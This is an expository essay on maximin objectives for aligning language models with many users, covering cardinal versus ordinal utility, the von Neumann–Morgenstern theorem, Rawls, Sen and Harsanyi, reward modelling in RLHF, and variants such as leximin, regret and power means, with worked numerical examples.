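# Maximin objectives over individual utilities and the cardinal preference estimates they require

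## Utility, preference strength and human feedback

A maximin objective ranks options by how well the worst-off person does under each and picks the highest-ranked one. Philosophers and economists developed the idea for taxes, laws and institutions. Researchers who train language models have since adopted it because one model usually serves many people who want different things from it.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses film reviews to set up a small case with two groups of people. The larger group wants text with a positive tone and hardly cares about length, while the smaller group wants short text and hardly cares about tone. Suppose a designer must choose one of two assistants to serve both groups. On a satisfaction scale (the figures are only illustrative), assistant A scores 9 with the larger group and 2 with the smaller, while assistant B scores 7 and 6. If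 the larger group makes up 80 per cent of users, A has the higher average, 7.6 against 6.8. A designer who judges each assistant by the group it serves worst picks B, because its lowest score is 6 and A's is 2.

The argument depends on those four numbers. The designer makes two comparisons, which need different kinds of information. The designer first compares 2 with 9, which are scores for different groups, to decide which group is worst off under A. The designer then compares 2 with 6, which are two scores for the same group.

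### Ordinal and cardinal utility

A utility function is a numerical measure of how good each outcome is for one person. The weakest kind, an ordinal utility function, represents only which of two outcomes the person prefers, not by how much. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent those preferences. As Wolfgang Schwarz notes in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, 100, 0 and −8 represent them equally well. For a finite set of outcomes, an ordinal utility function exists whenever the person can compare any two outcomes and the comparisons never run in a circle.

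Ordinal utilities are not enough to compare options with uncertain outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two gambles. One offers even odds of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and the other offers even odds of outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, so the new numbers are just as legitimate, but the second gamble now averages 5 and looks better. The problem applies to language models because a model typically draws its reply at random from many possible replies, so choosing a model means choosing a gamble for every user.

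Cardinal utility is utility whose differences can be compared in size. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found a way to derive it from preferences over lotteries as well as certain outcomes. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We can offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery over the other two cities, and vary the odds until the traveller is indifferent. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. A traveller who would accept the lottery even at a very low chance of Cardiff evidently thinks Bangkok is little better than Amsterdam.

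The method presupposes that people value a lottery at its expected utility, the sum of each prize's utility multiplied by its probability:

$$EU(L) = \sum_k p_k \, u(O_k).$$

Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out exactly when a person's preferences allow this. There are four conditions, which apply to lotteries as well as to sure outcomes:

- **Completeness.** Of any two options, the person finds one at least as good as the other.
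- **Transitivity.** If B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence.** If B is at least as good as A, it stays so when the person faces each of them mixed, at the same odds, with some third option.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem covers a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. A further technical assumption reduces a lottery over lotteries to a single lottery with the same overall odds. A person's preferences satisfy the four conditions if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, so any other function $u'$ with this property has the form $u' = a\,u + b$ with $a$ positive.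 If the traveller's scale had run from 1 for Amsterdam to 5 for Cardiff, Bangkok would have had to be 4.

People do not always meet the conditions. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, someone draws one of 100 tickets. Many people prefer a sure 2,400 dollars to a gamble with 33 tickets for 2,500 dollars, 66 for 2,400 and one for nothing. Many of the same people prefer 33 tickets for 2,500 dollars to 34 tickets for 2,400, with nothing on the rest. The two choices differ only in 66 tickets, which pay 2,400 dollars under both options in the first choice and nothing under both options in the second. Independence requires that these tickets not affect which option a person prefers, so no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function fits both answers.

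Some people also doubt continuity. Many say they would not accept any chance of death, however small, to gain ten dollars, though they would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. This suggests that their refusal reflects a reluctance to think about small risks more than a settled preference. Still, anyone who truly finds some outcome unacceptable at any probability has no utility function of this kind, and a designer who cares about the worst-served users can't assume that such people are rare.

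The theorem establishes that a function exists which predicts a person's choices among lotteries. Calling this function "strength of preference" requires the further claim that it measures how much the person wants each outcome. Schwarz lists that claim as a separate premise when he spells out the argument for maximising expected utility.

### Zero and unit

Temperature is the standard comparison for one person's cardinal utilities. Ratios of temperatures depend on the scale: 20 degrees Celsius is twice 10 degrees Celsius, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50, so the second is only about a third higher than the first. The relative size of steps is the same on both scales. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as big a step as going from 20 to 30, and both steps are 18 degrees in Fahrenheit. Similarly, it is meaningful to claim that a user gains more from a short answer over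 a medium one than from a medium answer over a long one, but not that the short answer is twice as good for that user as the long one.

Comparing utilities between two people is harder still. Each person's utility scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit, like a thermometer with an unknown scale. If one such thermometer reads 20 and another reads 60, we can't tell which is in the warmer room. We could work out the conversion by putting both thermometers in freezing water and then in boiling water, but lotteries provide no such shared reference points for two people's utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people with exactly the same preferences over every option, including lotteries. The options could range from living hell to a dream come true for one person and from bad to quite bad for the other, and their choices would never reveal the difference.

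In the designer's decision between A and B, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem permits adding 10 to both of the smaller group's scores, because their zero was arbitrary. That group then has 12 under A and 16 under B, so the larger group, with 9 and 7, becomes the worst off under both assistants. The maximin rule now picks A instead of B, although nobody's preferences have changed. A maximin objective therefore needs a way to compare one person's level of utility with another's, which the theorem does not provide.

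### Rawls, Sen and the worst-off person

The idea of judging an arrangement by its worst-off members owes most of its modern standing to John Rawls and his *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His difference principle allows social and economic inequalities only where they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* explains that the principle requires a society to adopt the economic system under which the least advantaged class does better than under any other feasible system, while preserving equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. Rawls used "least advantaged" to mean a class, not the single unhappiest individual. In his early formulation, this class was people on half the median income, or people with the income and wealth of unskilled workers.

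Rawls also did not measure advantage in utility. He used what he called primary social goods, which any rational person presumably wants whatever else they want: rights, liberties and opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. Sen (1979) noted in *Equality of What?* that the criterion of worst-off utility is often attributed to Rawls, though not by Rawls himself.

Who counts as worst off depends on what the rule measures. Sen describes a person so hard to please that they need champagne and caviar to be as content as others are with a sandwich and beer. A rule that raises the lowest utility gives resources to that person. Rawls's rule does not, because he held people responsible for their own ends. Rawls also objected to counting satisfactions because some people enjoy seeing others with less liberty, and he thought such enjoyment gave them no claim at all. Both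 points apply to an assistant. If the designer takes utilities as given, a user whom almost no reply satisfies can determine the choice for everyone, and so can a user who is content only when the assistant belittles other people.

Sen objected to using primary goods to compare how well off people are. Two people with equal incomes can lead very different lives if one of them has a serious disability, and the difference principle gives that person nothing extra for it. Rawls accepted that a single index of goods would be unfair to people with serious disabilities, and left their care to other principles. Sen proposed comparing people by their capabilities instead, meaning what they are able to do and be. He also gave the name welfarism to the view that the goodness of a state of affairs depends only on people's utilities in it. A maximin objective over individual utilities is welfarist, so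 its defenders cannot simply appeal to Rawls's authority or to his arguments that depend on primary goods.

Rawls's arguments do not rest on extreme caution either. The word "maximin" also names a rule for decisions under uncertainty, which is to pick the option whose worst possible result is least bad. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, called this rule and the standard for fair distribution "two very different things". He did use the rule against utilitarianism, but later wrote that it could not by itself justify the difference principle, because a rival scheme could guarantee everyone a decent minimum and then maximise average utility. The worst outcome under that scheme is tolerable, so extreme caution no longer decides between it and the difference principle. Rawls objected to the scheme mainly on grounds of reciprocity, since under the difference principle the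 better off never gain at the expense of the worse off. The designer of an assistant could adopt the rival scheme by setting a floor for every user and optimising the average above it.

The version that uses utility came from social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences or interests into one judgement for the group. In *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) described how Lionel Robbins influenced economists in the 1930s to believe that comparing different people's utilities had no scientific basis. That left them with each person's ranking, roughly the information in a set of ballots. Sen studied what becomes possible when different kinds of comparison between people are allowed again. When the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (1998) awarded him the economics prize, it credited him with showing that the worst-off criterion assumes comparable levels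 of utility, whereas the utilitarian sum assumes comparable differences. Chakraborty and colleagues drew their objective for language models from this tradition.

### From comparisons to a trained model

An assistant's behaviour is described by a policy, a rule that gives the probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ of each response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Developers shape this policy by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using people's judgements of sample responses. Chakraborty and colleagues describe RLHF in three steps.

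Developers start with a model already trained to predict text and train it further on good examples of the task, such as dialogue or summaries. The result is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

Next comes the reward model, a learned function $r(x, y)$ that scores responses so as to predict human preferences. The reference policy produces pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a human annotator marks the better one of each pair. Each mark is a piece of ordinal information. To turn the marks into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response rises with the utility difference through a logistic curve. For one person $i$ with utility function $u_i$,

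$$\Pr(i \text{ prefers } y \text{ to } y') = \sigma\big(\beta_i\,[u_i(y) - u_i(y')]\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

The factor $\beta_i$ measures how consistently the person chooses, with lower values meaning noisier choices. With $\beta_i = 1$, a utility difference of zero makes the choice a coin toss, a difference of 1 gives the better response a 73 per cent chance, and a difference of 2 gives it 88 per cent. A difference of 1 with $\beta_i = 2$ also gives 88 per cent, so the choice frequency alone is not enough to tell a stronger preference from more consistent choices. The standard pipeline uses one reward function for everybody and puts the reward difference straight into the curve, without a $\beta_i$.

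Fitting the reward model means choosing the function that makes the recorded choices most probable. Each comparison with winner $y^+$ and loser $y^-$ adds a penalty of

$$\log\big(1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}\big),$$

and training pushes the total down. If the model scores the winner 2 points above the loser, the penalty is about 0.13. If it has them the wrong way round by the same margin, the penalty is about 2.13.

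Finally, developers train the policy to earn a high reward without moving too far from where it started:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \tau \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the expected reward of the policy's random responses. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution departs from another, and the number $\tau$ sets the price of departure. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the ideal solution, in which the new probability of each response is proportional to

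$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}.$$

Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and one scores one point higher. The higher-scoring response gets 73 per cent of the probability at $\tau = 1$ and 98 per cent at $\tau = 0.25$. A small error in the reward can therefore cause a large change in behaviour when the penalty is weak.

This last step treats the reward as cardinal. It averages reward over random responses, as expected utility averages over the prizes in a lottery, and it trades reward against divergence at a fixed rate. But the annotators only marked which of two responses they preferred. Any information in the reward model about strength of preference comes from how often people chose one response over another, converted into reward differences using the logistic function.

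With many annotators, those frequencies mix how strongly each annotator prefers a response with how many annotators prefer it. Halpern and colleagues observe that the usual method treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. Suppose 70 per cent of the labels favour one response. Every annotator might lean mildly towards it and pick it seven times in ten, or seven annotators in ten might always pick it while the other three always reject it. The pooled data and the reward fitted to them are the same in both cases, but only in the second does the favoured response consistently fail a group of people.

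## The maximin objective for choosing a policy

Suppose for now that the designer knows everyone's utilities and has already put them on one common scale. Write $u_i(x,y)$ for the utility that person $i$ gets from response $y$ to prompt $x$. A policy draws its responses at random, so it gives each person an expected utility:

$$U_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[u_i(x,y)\big].$$

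The maximin objective is to choose the policy that makes the lowest of these as high as possible:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{i}\;U_i(\pi).$$

The formula first averages over the policy's random responses separately for each person, then takes the lowest average. Reversing these steps can lead to a different policy.

### Two users and three responses

Suppose there is one prompt, two users and three possible responses:

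| Response | Utility for user 1 | Utility for user 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 |
| c | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If the designer must choose a single response, the maximin choice is c, because its lowest utility is 0.4 and the other two each give one user 0. But a policy can also randomise. A policy that gives a half the time and b half the time gives each user an expected utility of 0.5. No policy has a higher minimum, because the two expected utilities add up to $1-0.2\,\pi(c)$ and the lower one is at most half of that. The minimum reaches 0.5 only if the policy never uses c.

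Now take the minimum inside the expectation. Each response then scores the utility of whoever it serves worst, and the policy scores the average:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\min_i u_i(y)\Big]=\max_\pi\;0.4\,\pi(c).$$

The best policy is now to give c every time. The even mix of a and b scores 0, because every draw leaves one user with nothing.

Zhong, Gao and colleagues use almost the same example in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), except that the compromise is worth 1/2 to each party. They conclude that an egalitarian rule selects the compromise. This is true if the policy must always give the same response. If it may randomise, a coin toss between the two extremes also gives each party 1/2 in expectation, so it ties with the compromise under the maximin objective.

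### Fair prospects and fair results

The even mix gives the two users equal prospects, which is usually called *ex ante* fairness. Response c satisfies *ex post* fairness because the users' results are equal.

One argument for equal prospects is that both users prefer an expected 0.5 to a certain 0.4, so a designer who insists on c makes both worse off by their own judgment to avoid an inequality between them. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (Diamond, 1967) gives another argument. If two people have equal claims to something that only one can have, tossing a coin seems fairer than handing it to one of them, even though one person goes without either way.

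The opposing worry is that a policy can seem fair on average without treating people fairly in any run. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares a coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) with a certain outcome just short of (0.5, 0.5). It measures welfare by the geometric mean, which is zero whenever anyone has nothing. The coin toss looks slightly better if we average each person's utility first, yet its welfare is zero in every run. The paper therefore averages welfare over runs, which favours the certain outcome but makes the optimisation harder. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead applies the welfare function to expected returns.

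In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) tie the choice to how often the policy runs. Expected utilities suit a policy that runs many times, because its rewards accumulate, and the other order suits a case where only a single run matters. An assistant usually answers many prompts. If our two users both read the same 100 replies, with a fresh coin toss between a and b for each, the less lucky user averages about 0.46 per reply, more than the 0.4 from c. This argument for expected utilities fails if the designer tosses the coin only once, at release, or if one reply matters far more to a user than all the others.

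A stricter standard, called ex post, requires every possible result to be fair. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) distinguishes this from the average of the worst-off person's result. Randomising does not help meet the stricter standard, because a random policy's worst possible result is no better than the worst response it might draw. *Randomized Online Fair Division* (2026) proves a version of this for goods that arrive one at a time. Giving each good to a person picked uniformly at random is exactly fair in expectation there, but one person may end up with everything.

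*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) uses a separate test for each kind of policy. It judges a single fixed statement by the lowest utility it gives anyone. A random policy passes if no group of people could do better for itself by taking its proportional share of the probability and using it as it likes. The even mix passes this second test. Response c fails because User 1, who is half the population, could put half the probability on a and get 0.5 from that share alone, more than the 0.4 from c.

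From here on, "maximin objective" means the version that takes expected utilities first.

### The weights game

The lowest number in a list is also the lowest weighted average of the list, because the lowest average comes from putting all the weight on the smallest entry. The objective therefore has an equivalent form,

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{w}\;\sum_i w_i\,U_i(\pi),\qquad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i=1,$$

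which is a game. The designer picks a policy, and an imaginary adversary picks weights on people to make the weighted average as low as possible. The weighted average is linear in the policy's probabilities and linear in the weights, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem the game has the same value whichever player moves first.

Suppose the adversary moves first and puts weight $\lambda$ on user 1. Responses a, b and c then score $\lambda$, $1-\lambda$ and 0.4, and the designer picks the response with the highest score. The adversary does best with $\lambda=1/2$, which limits the designer to 0.5. This confirms that no policy can guarantee both users more than 0.5. If the designer can't randomise, however, the order of moves matters, because the designer gets 0.4 by moving first and 0.5 by moving second.

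When the prompts and responses are few enough to list, the designer can solve the game as a linear programme, a problem with a linear goal and linear constraints that standard software solves quickly. For a single prompt it is:

$$\text{maximise } t \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_y \pi(y)\,u_i(y)\ge t \;\text{ for every } i,\qquad \sum_y\pi(y)=1,\quad \pi(y)\ge 0.$$

The programme maximises $t$, a lower bound on everyone's expected utility. The solver also returns the adversary's best weights, which are the dual values of the constraints.

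Finding those weights and then training a policy on the weighted average can fail badly. With weights of one half each, a policy that always gives *a* scores 0.5, the same as the even mix, but it gives user 2 a utility of 0.

A language model has far too many possible responses for a linear programme, so designers use an iterative method. Each round, the designer finds a good policy $\pi_t$ for the current weights, and the weights then shift towards whoever did badly:

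$$w_i \;\leftarrow\; \frac{w_i\,e^{-\eta\,U_i(\pi_t)}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{-\eta\,U_j(\pi_t)}},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the shift. Take $\eta=0.5$ and start with equal weights. Responses a and b tie, and say the designer picks a. User 1 gets 1 and user 2 gets 0, so the weights move to 0.38 and 0.62. The best response is now b, which moves the weights back to equal, and the cycle repeats.

Here, every round gives one user nothing, but the average over an even number of rounds is the even mix. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) states the general rule for games of this kind, though it does not apply it to weights on people. If both sides learn by a suitable method, their average play approaches equilibrium. The error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, so four times as many rounds halve it.

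The training loop of Chakraborty and colleagues is an abrupt version of this method, in which each round puts all the weight on the lowest-scoring group and takes one training step towards that group's reward. The loop outputs the last policy rather than the average, so the averaging result does not directly apply. If each step went all the way to the best response, the loop would alternate between a and b forever. Small steps and a penalty for moving away from the reference policy can each damp this oscillation.

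### The penalty for leaving the reference policy

In the penalised objective, everyone shares one penalty, which stands outside the minimum:

$$\max_\pi\;\Big[\min_i U_i(\pi)\;-\;\tau\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

For any fixed weights, the best policy has the form already familiar from ordinary RLHF, with the weighted sum of utilities in place of the single reward:

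$$\pi_w(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\sum_i w_i\,u_i(x,y)\Big).$$

Each set of weights has exactly one best policy. The shortcut that failed before now works, because the best policy for the adversary's weights must be the maximin policy.

The penalty also limits how much the objective can help the worst off. Suppose the reference policy has a 90 per cent chance of giving a and a 5 per cent chance each of giving b and c, so it already serves user 1 far better.

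| | Weight on user 2 | Probabilities of a, b, c | Utility of user 1 | Utility of user 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | – | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Strong penalty, τ = 1 | 1 | 0.81, 0.12, 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| Weak penalty, τ = 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.48, 0.48, 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the strong penalty, the adversary puts all the weight on user 2, who still gets only 0.15. A policy trained on a maximin objective can therefore stay very unequal if the model it started from was unequal. For another training method with the same kind of penalty, Halpern and colleagues compare the result with the best policy that is no further from the reference. This comparison tests the method fairly, but it doesn't address whether the designer should have let the policy move further.

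### Ties, regret and power means

The minimum depends only on the utility of the worst off, so it doesn't reflect gains to others, even when those gains harm no one. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an example with two people and two actions. The first person gets 1 from either action. The second person gets 1 from the first action and 2 from the second. The second action is plainly better, but the minimum is 1 for both actions.

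Leximin breaks ties that maximin leaves. It compares two policies by their worst-off person and, if those tie, by their second worst off, and so on. For example, it prefers utilities of (1, 2) to (1, 1). A designer can compute it by maximizing the lowest utility, holding that minimum fixed, and then maximizing the next-lowest. Leximin matters most when no policy can help the worst-off person. If that person gets 0 whatever the assistant does, every policy ties under maximin, and leximin compares them by the next-worst-off person. But leximin helps only when utilities tie exactly, and noisy estimates rarely will.

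Another variant looks at how much each person loses compared with the best the designer could have done for them:

$$\min_\pi\;\max_i\;\Big[\max_{\pi'}U_i(\pi')-U_i(\pi)\Big].$$

The quantity in brackets is the person's regret. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists both Leonard Savage's minimax regret and Abraham Wald's maximin among the rules for choosing when the odds are unknown. Here people take the place of unknown states of the world.

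In the opening example, assistant A scores 9 with the larger group and 2 with the smaller, and assistant B scores 7 and 6. The regrets are 0 and 4 under A, and 2 and 0 under B, so B is chosen because its largest regret is smaller. Adding 10 to the smaller group's scores reversed the maximin choice, but it leaves every regret unchanged. The regret version therefore requires utility differences to be comparable between people, but not utility levels. It also reduces the influence of someone who is hard to please, because a person whom no policy can raise above 0.1 on a scale starting at 0 never has a regret above 0.1.

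The drawback is that regret depends on which other options are available. If we add a third assistant that scores 12 with the larger group and 0 with the smaller, the largest regrets become 4 for A, 5 for B and 6 for the third assistant. A now wins, although neither group's scores for A or B have changed.

Power means connect maximin to the average. For $n$ people with positive utilities,

$$M_p(U)=\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n U_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

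The exponent $p=1$ gives the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, which economists call Nash welfare, and as $p$ falls towards $-\infty$, it approaches the minimum. Kim and colleagues note that this is the only family of welfare functions that meets several standard requirements, including invariance to rescaling all utilities by the same factor.

How close a power mean comes to the minimum depends on how many people there are. For negative $p$,

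$$\min_i U_i\;\le\;M_p(U)\;\le\;n^{1/|p|}\,\min_i U_i.$$

With $p=-10$, the power mean exceeds the minimum by at most 7 per cent for two people, but it can be almost four times the minimum for a million. To guarantee that the best policy for the power mean gets at least 90 per cent of the highest achievable minimum, a designer needs an exponent of about −6.6 for two people and about −131 for a million.

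Kim and colleagues warn that a small change in the exponent $p$ can dramatically alter which policy is best. They suggest computing a short list of policies that includes, for every exponent, one that scores within a chosen factor of the best, and letting the decision-maker examine how each policy affects people. For a health programme that had to ration staff contacts, three policies were enough to reach at least 60 per cent of the best score at every exponent.

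Designers sometimes also give people unequal importance weights. *Who Should We Listen to More* (2026), which studies how to share a limited budget for collecting feedback, proves that these weights stop affecting the choice when the exponent is sufficiently negative. If only one allocation maximises the minimum, the weighted and unweighted power means then both select it. Generalised Gini functions can also move from the average towards the minimum. They rank people from worst off to best off and give each rank a smaller weight than the one before it.

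### People, groups and prompts

The minimum can be taken over groups or over individuals. Chakraborty and colleagues take it over groups, scoring each group by its members' average utility. If nine members of a group have utility 0.9 and the tenth has 0, the group scores 0.81 and may look well served. A minimum over individuals would reflect the tenth person's utility of 0, but it requires a utility estimate for every user, and a single estimate can determine the whole policy.

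Groups can also overlap, as when a user is an elderly nurse who speaks French. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that training a separate policy for each group works only if no one belongs to two of them. Training one for every combination of $K$ groups can require solving up to $2^K$ training problems, each with a small share of the data.

The same paper notes that deployed assistants often have information about the user, such as custom instructions or stored memory. This can remove the conflict. If the assistant can tell our two users apart, it gives a to the first and b to the second, and both get 1. A hard maximin problem remains when people share one output, when the assistant can't tell who is asking, or when it should not adapt to them.

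Variety across prompts can have the same effect as the coin toss, because $U_i$ averages over prompts and so lets good answers in one area make up for bad ones in another. Suppose an assistant answers every cooking question with a and every travel question with b, and both users ask the same number of each. Each user averages 0.5, which is better than the 0.4 from c. If the designer instead takes the minimum across users for each prompt and then averages over prompts, this assistant scores 0 and c is better.

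Taking the minimum over prompts as well as people is stricter than taking it over people alone. It protects a user from one disastrous answer, but if some prompt has no good answer, that prompt sets the minimum and every policy ties. If $U_i$ instead averages over prompts, it should average over the prompts that person $i$ sends rather than everyone's, because someone who asks mainly about medicine is well served if the medical answers are good.

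### Harsanyi's objection

A strict maximin objective gives the worst-off person absolute priority, however little that person gains and however much everyone else loses. The economist John Harsanyi made this central to his attack on Rawls. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), he imagines a doctor with enough antibiotic for only one of two pneumonia patients. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. As Harsanyi reads the difference principle, the doctor must treat the cancer patient, who is worse off, although the drug would do the other patient far more good.

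Suppose one policy gives two users utilities of (0.40, 0.40) and another gives them (0.39, 0.99). Maximin selects the first because its minimum is higher, even though the second would give one user 0.59 more and the other only 0.01 less. It would still select the first if a million other users would each gain 0.59 under the second. Leximin, which Harsanyi reports Rawls favoured where a more specific principle was needed, also selects the first, because the two minimums do not tie.

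A power mean with exponent −10 ranks the second policy higher, by about 0.418 to 0.400. It still protects the worse-off user strongly, since it would favor the first policy if the second left that user below about 0.373. The same exponent gives far less protection in a large population, where it would favor a policy that lowered one person from 0.40 to about 0.10 to raise a million others from 0.40 to 0.99. A designer who uses a power mean to avoid Harsanyi's objection therefore has to account for population size when setting the exponent.

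Rawls replied in 1974 that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and was never meant for a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi answered that the examples do not depend on scale, because a health service whose decisions affect hundreds of thousands of people must also choose whether to give priority to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill. He also asked how many people could be enough for one moral principle to replace another.

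Harsanyi is right that numbers alone can't make the difference. Rawls has a better answer, which is that the difference principle governs only the basic economic institutions that shape people's whole lives. But that answer does not help the designer of an assistant, because how an assistant phrases its replies is not one of those institutions, so on this reading the principle does not apply to it.

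Rawls also argued that sacrificing one person's interests for a greater total treats that person merely as a means. Harsanyi thought this stretched Kant's idea too far, since denying someone a resource they had no prior claim to is not using them. If it were, the argument would apply even more strongly to a rule that sacrifices one person's vital need to another's trivial one.

Although Harsanyi disagreed with maximin in theory, he accepted that it usually recommends policies similar to those of utilitarianism. He also thought it a useful approximation in areas such as income tax, because it needs less detailed comparison of different people's utilities.

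### The case for adding utilities

Harsanyi proposed maximising average utility and gave two arguments for it. In the first, someone chooses between societies without knowing who they will be, with an equal chance of being any of the $n$ people. Their expected utility is $\frac1n\sum_i u_i$, so a person who maximises expected utility picks the society with the highest average. Harsanyi objected that using the maximin rule in this position amounts to assuming that one will almost certainly be the worst-off person.

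Rawls did not accept that the chooser should use probabilities at all. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the disagreement comes from different moral ideals, not from an error in decision theory by either side. Harsanyi's assumption of equal chances expresses impersonality, while Rawls's refusal to use probabilities expresses autonomy and reciprocity.

The second argument is the aggregation theorem, which Harsanyi published in 1955. It has three premises:

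- Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
- The planner's ranking of lotteries satisfies them too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the planner is indifferent as well.

The conclusion is that the planner's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individual ones:

$$W=\sum_i a_i\,u_i+\text{constant}.$$

The third premise implies that the planner's evaluation of a lottery depends only on the list of people's expected utilities. The second implies that this evaluation is linear in the probabilities, so it must be a weighted sum of those expected utilities. If the planner also prefers any option that at least one person prefers and nobody opposes, all the weights are positive. The theorem does not determine the weights, so treating everyone equally still requires a way to compare one person's unit of utility with another's.

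In the two-user example, each kind of maximin violates a different premise. If the planner takes expected utilities first and then the minimum, a and b are equally good, with a minimum of 0 each. The independence condition then requires an even mix of the two to be as good as either, but the mix has a minimum of 0.5, so this version violates the second premise. If the planner takes the minimum first and then the expectation, the planner satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions but picks c, although both users prefer the mix. This violates the third premise once we strengthen it to respect unanimous preferences.

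Alignment researchers rely on this result. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025), for example, cites it to justify measuring social welfare by average utility. Whether it should persuade a designer depends largely on whether they think Diamond's coin toss is fairer than favouring user 1 every time. A planner who adds utilities gives a, b and the even mix the same total of 1, and so has no reason to prefer the coin toss. Anyone who thinks the toss is fairer rejects independence for the planner, which the theorem assumes, so they need not accept its conclusion.

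Another objection, from Rawls, is that the von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities in the theorem's sum reflect people's attitudes to gambling, which have no moral importance. Harsanyi replied that these utilities measure how much people care about things. He argued that a person who pays 5 dollars for a one-in-a-thousand chance of 1,000 dollars shows that 1,000 dollars matters at least a thousand times as much to them as 5 dollars. But the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem leaves open whether the utilities measure strength of preference in this way.

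Maximizing average utility can also leave a group very badly off unnecessarily. *Who Should We Listen to More* constructs cases with two groups where the first needs an average utility of 1 and the budget could meet both groups' needs. Every allocation that maximizes the unweighted average leaves the first group with an average utility as close to zero as we like.

Prioritarians take a position between the two. They hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but that a large enough benefit to someone better off can outweigh it. A prioritarian designer maximises

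$$\sum_i g\big(U_i(\pi)\big),$$

where $g$ rises ever more slowly as utility increases. If $g$ is the square root, a small gain for someone at 0.04 counts five times as much as the same gain for someone at 1. This function prefers (0.39, 0.99) to (0.40, 0.40), by 1.62 to 1.26. Power means with a finite exponent below 1 rank policies in the same way as a prioritarian sum, so an exponent of −10 is a very strong form of the view.

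The middle position still requires choosing whether to evaluate prospects or results. If we take the square root of expected utilities, the even mix beats c by 1.41 to 1.26. If we instead take the square root of the utilities in each result before averaging, the mix scores only 1, and c wins.

Prioritarianism is also more sensitive than maximin to where the utility scale starts. If we add 1 to everybody's utility, maximin makes the same choices, because the order of people and policies has not changed. But the prioritarian who counted a gain at 0.04 five times as heavily as a gain at 1 now compares people at 1.04 and 2, and counts the worse-off person's gain only about 1.4 times as heavily.

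## Why rankings are not enough

Maximin needs no cardinal utility when the designer chooses between outcomes that are certain. In the opening example, assistant A scores 9 with the larger group and 2 with the smaller, and assistant B scores 7 and 6. Cubing every score gives 729 and 8 for A, and 343 and 216 for B. The smaller group is still worse off under both assistants, and it still scores higher under B, so the designer still picks B. But cubing can change which assistant has the higher average. If the groups were equally large, B's average would be higher before cubing (6.5 against 5.5) and A's would be higher afterwards (368.5 against 279.5).

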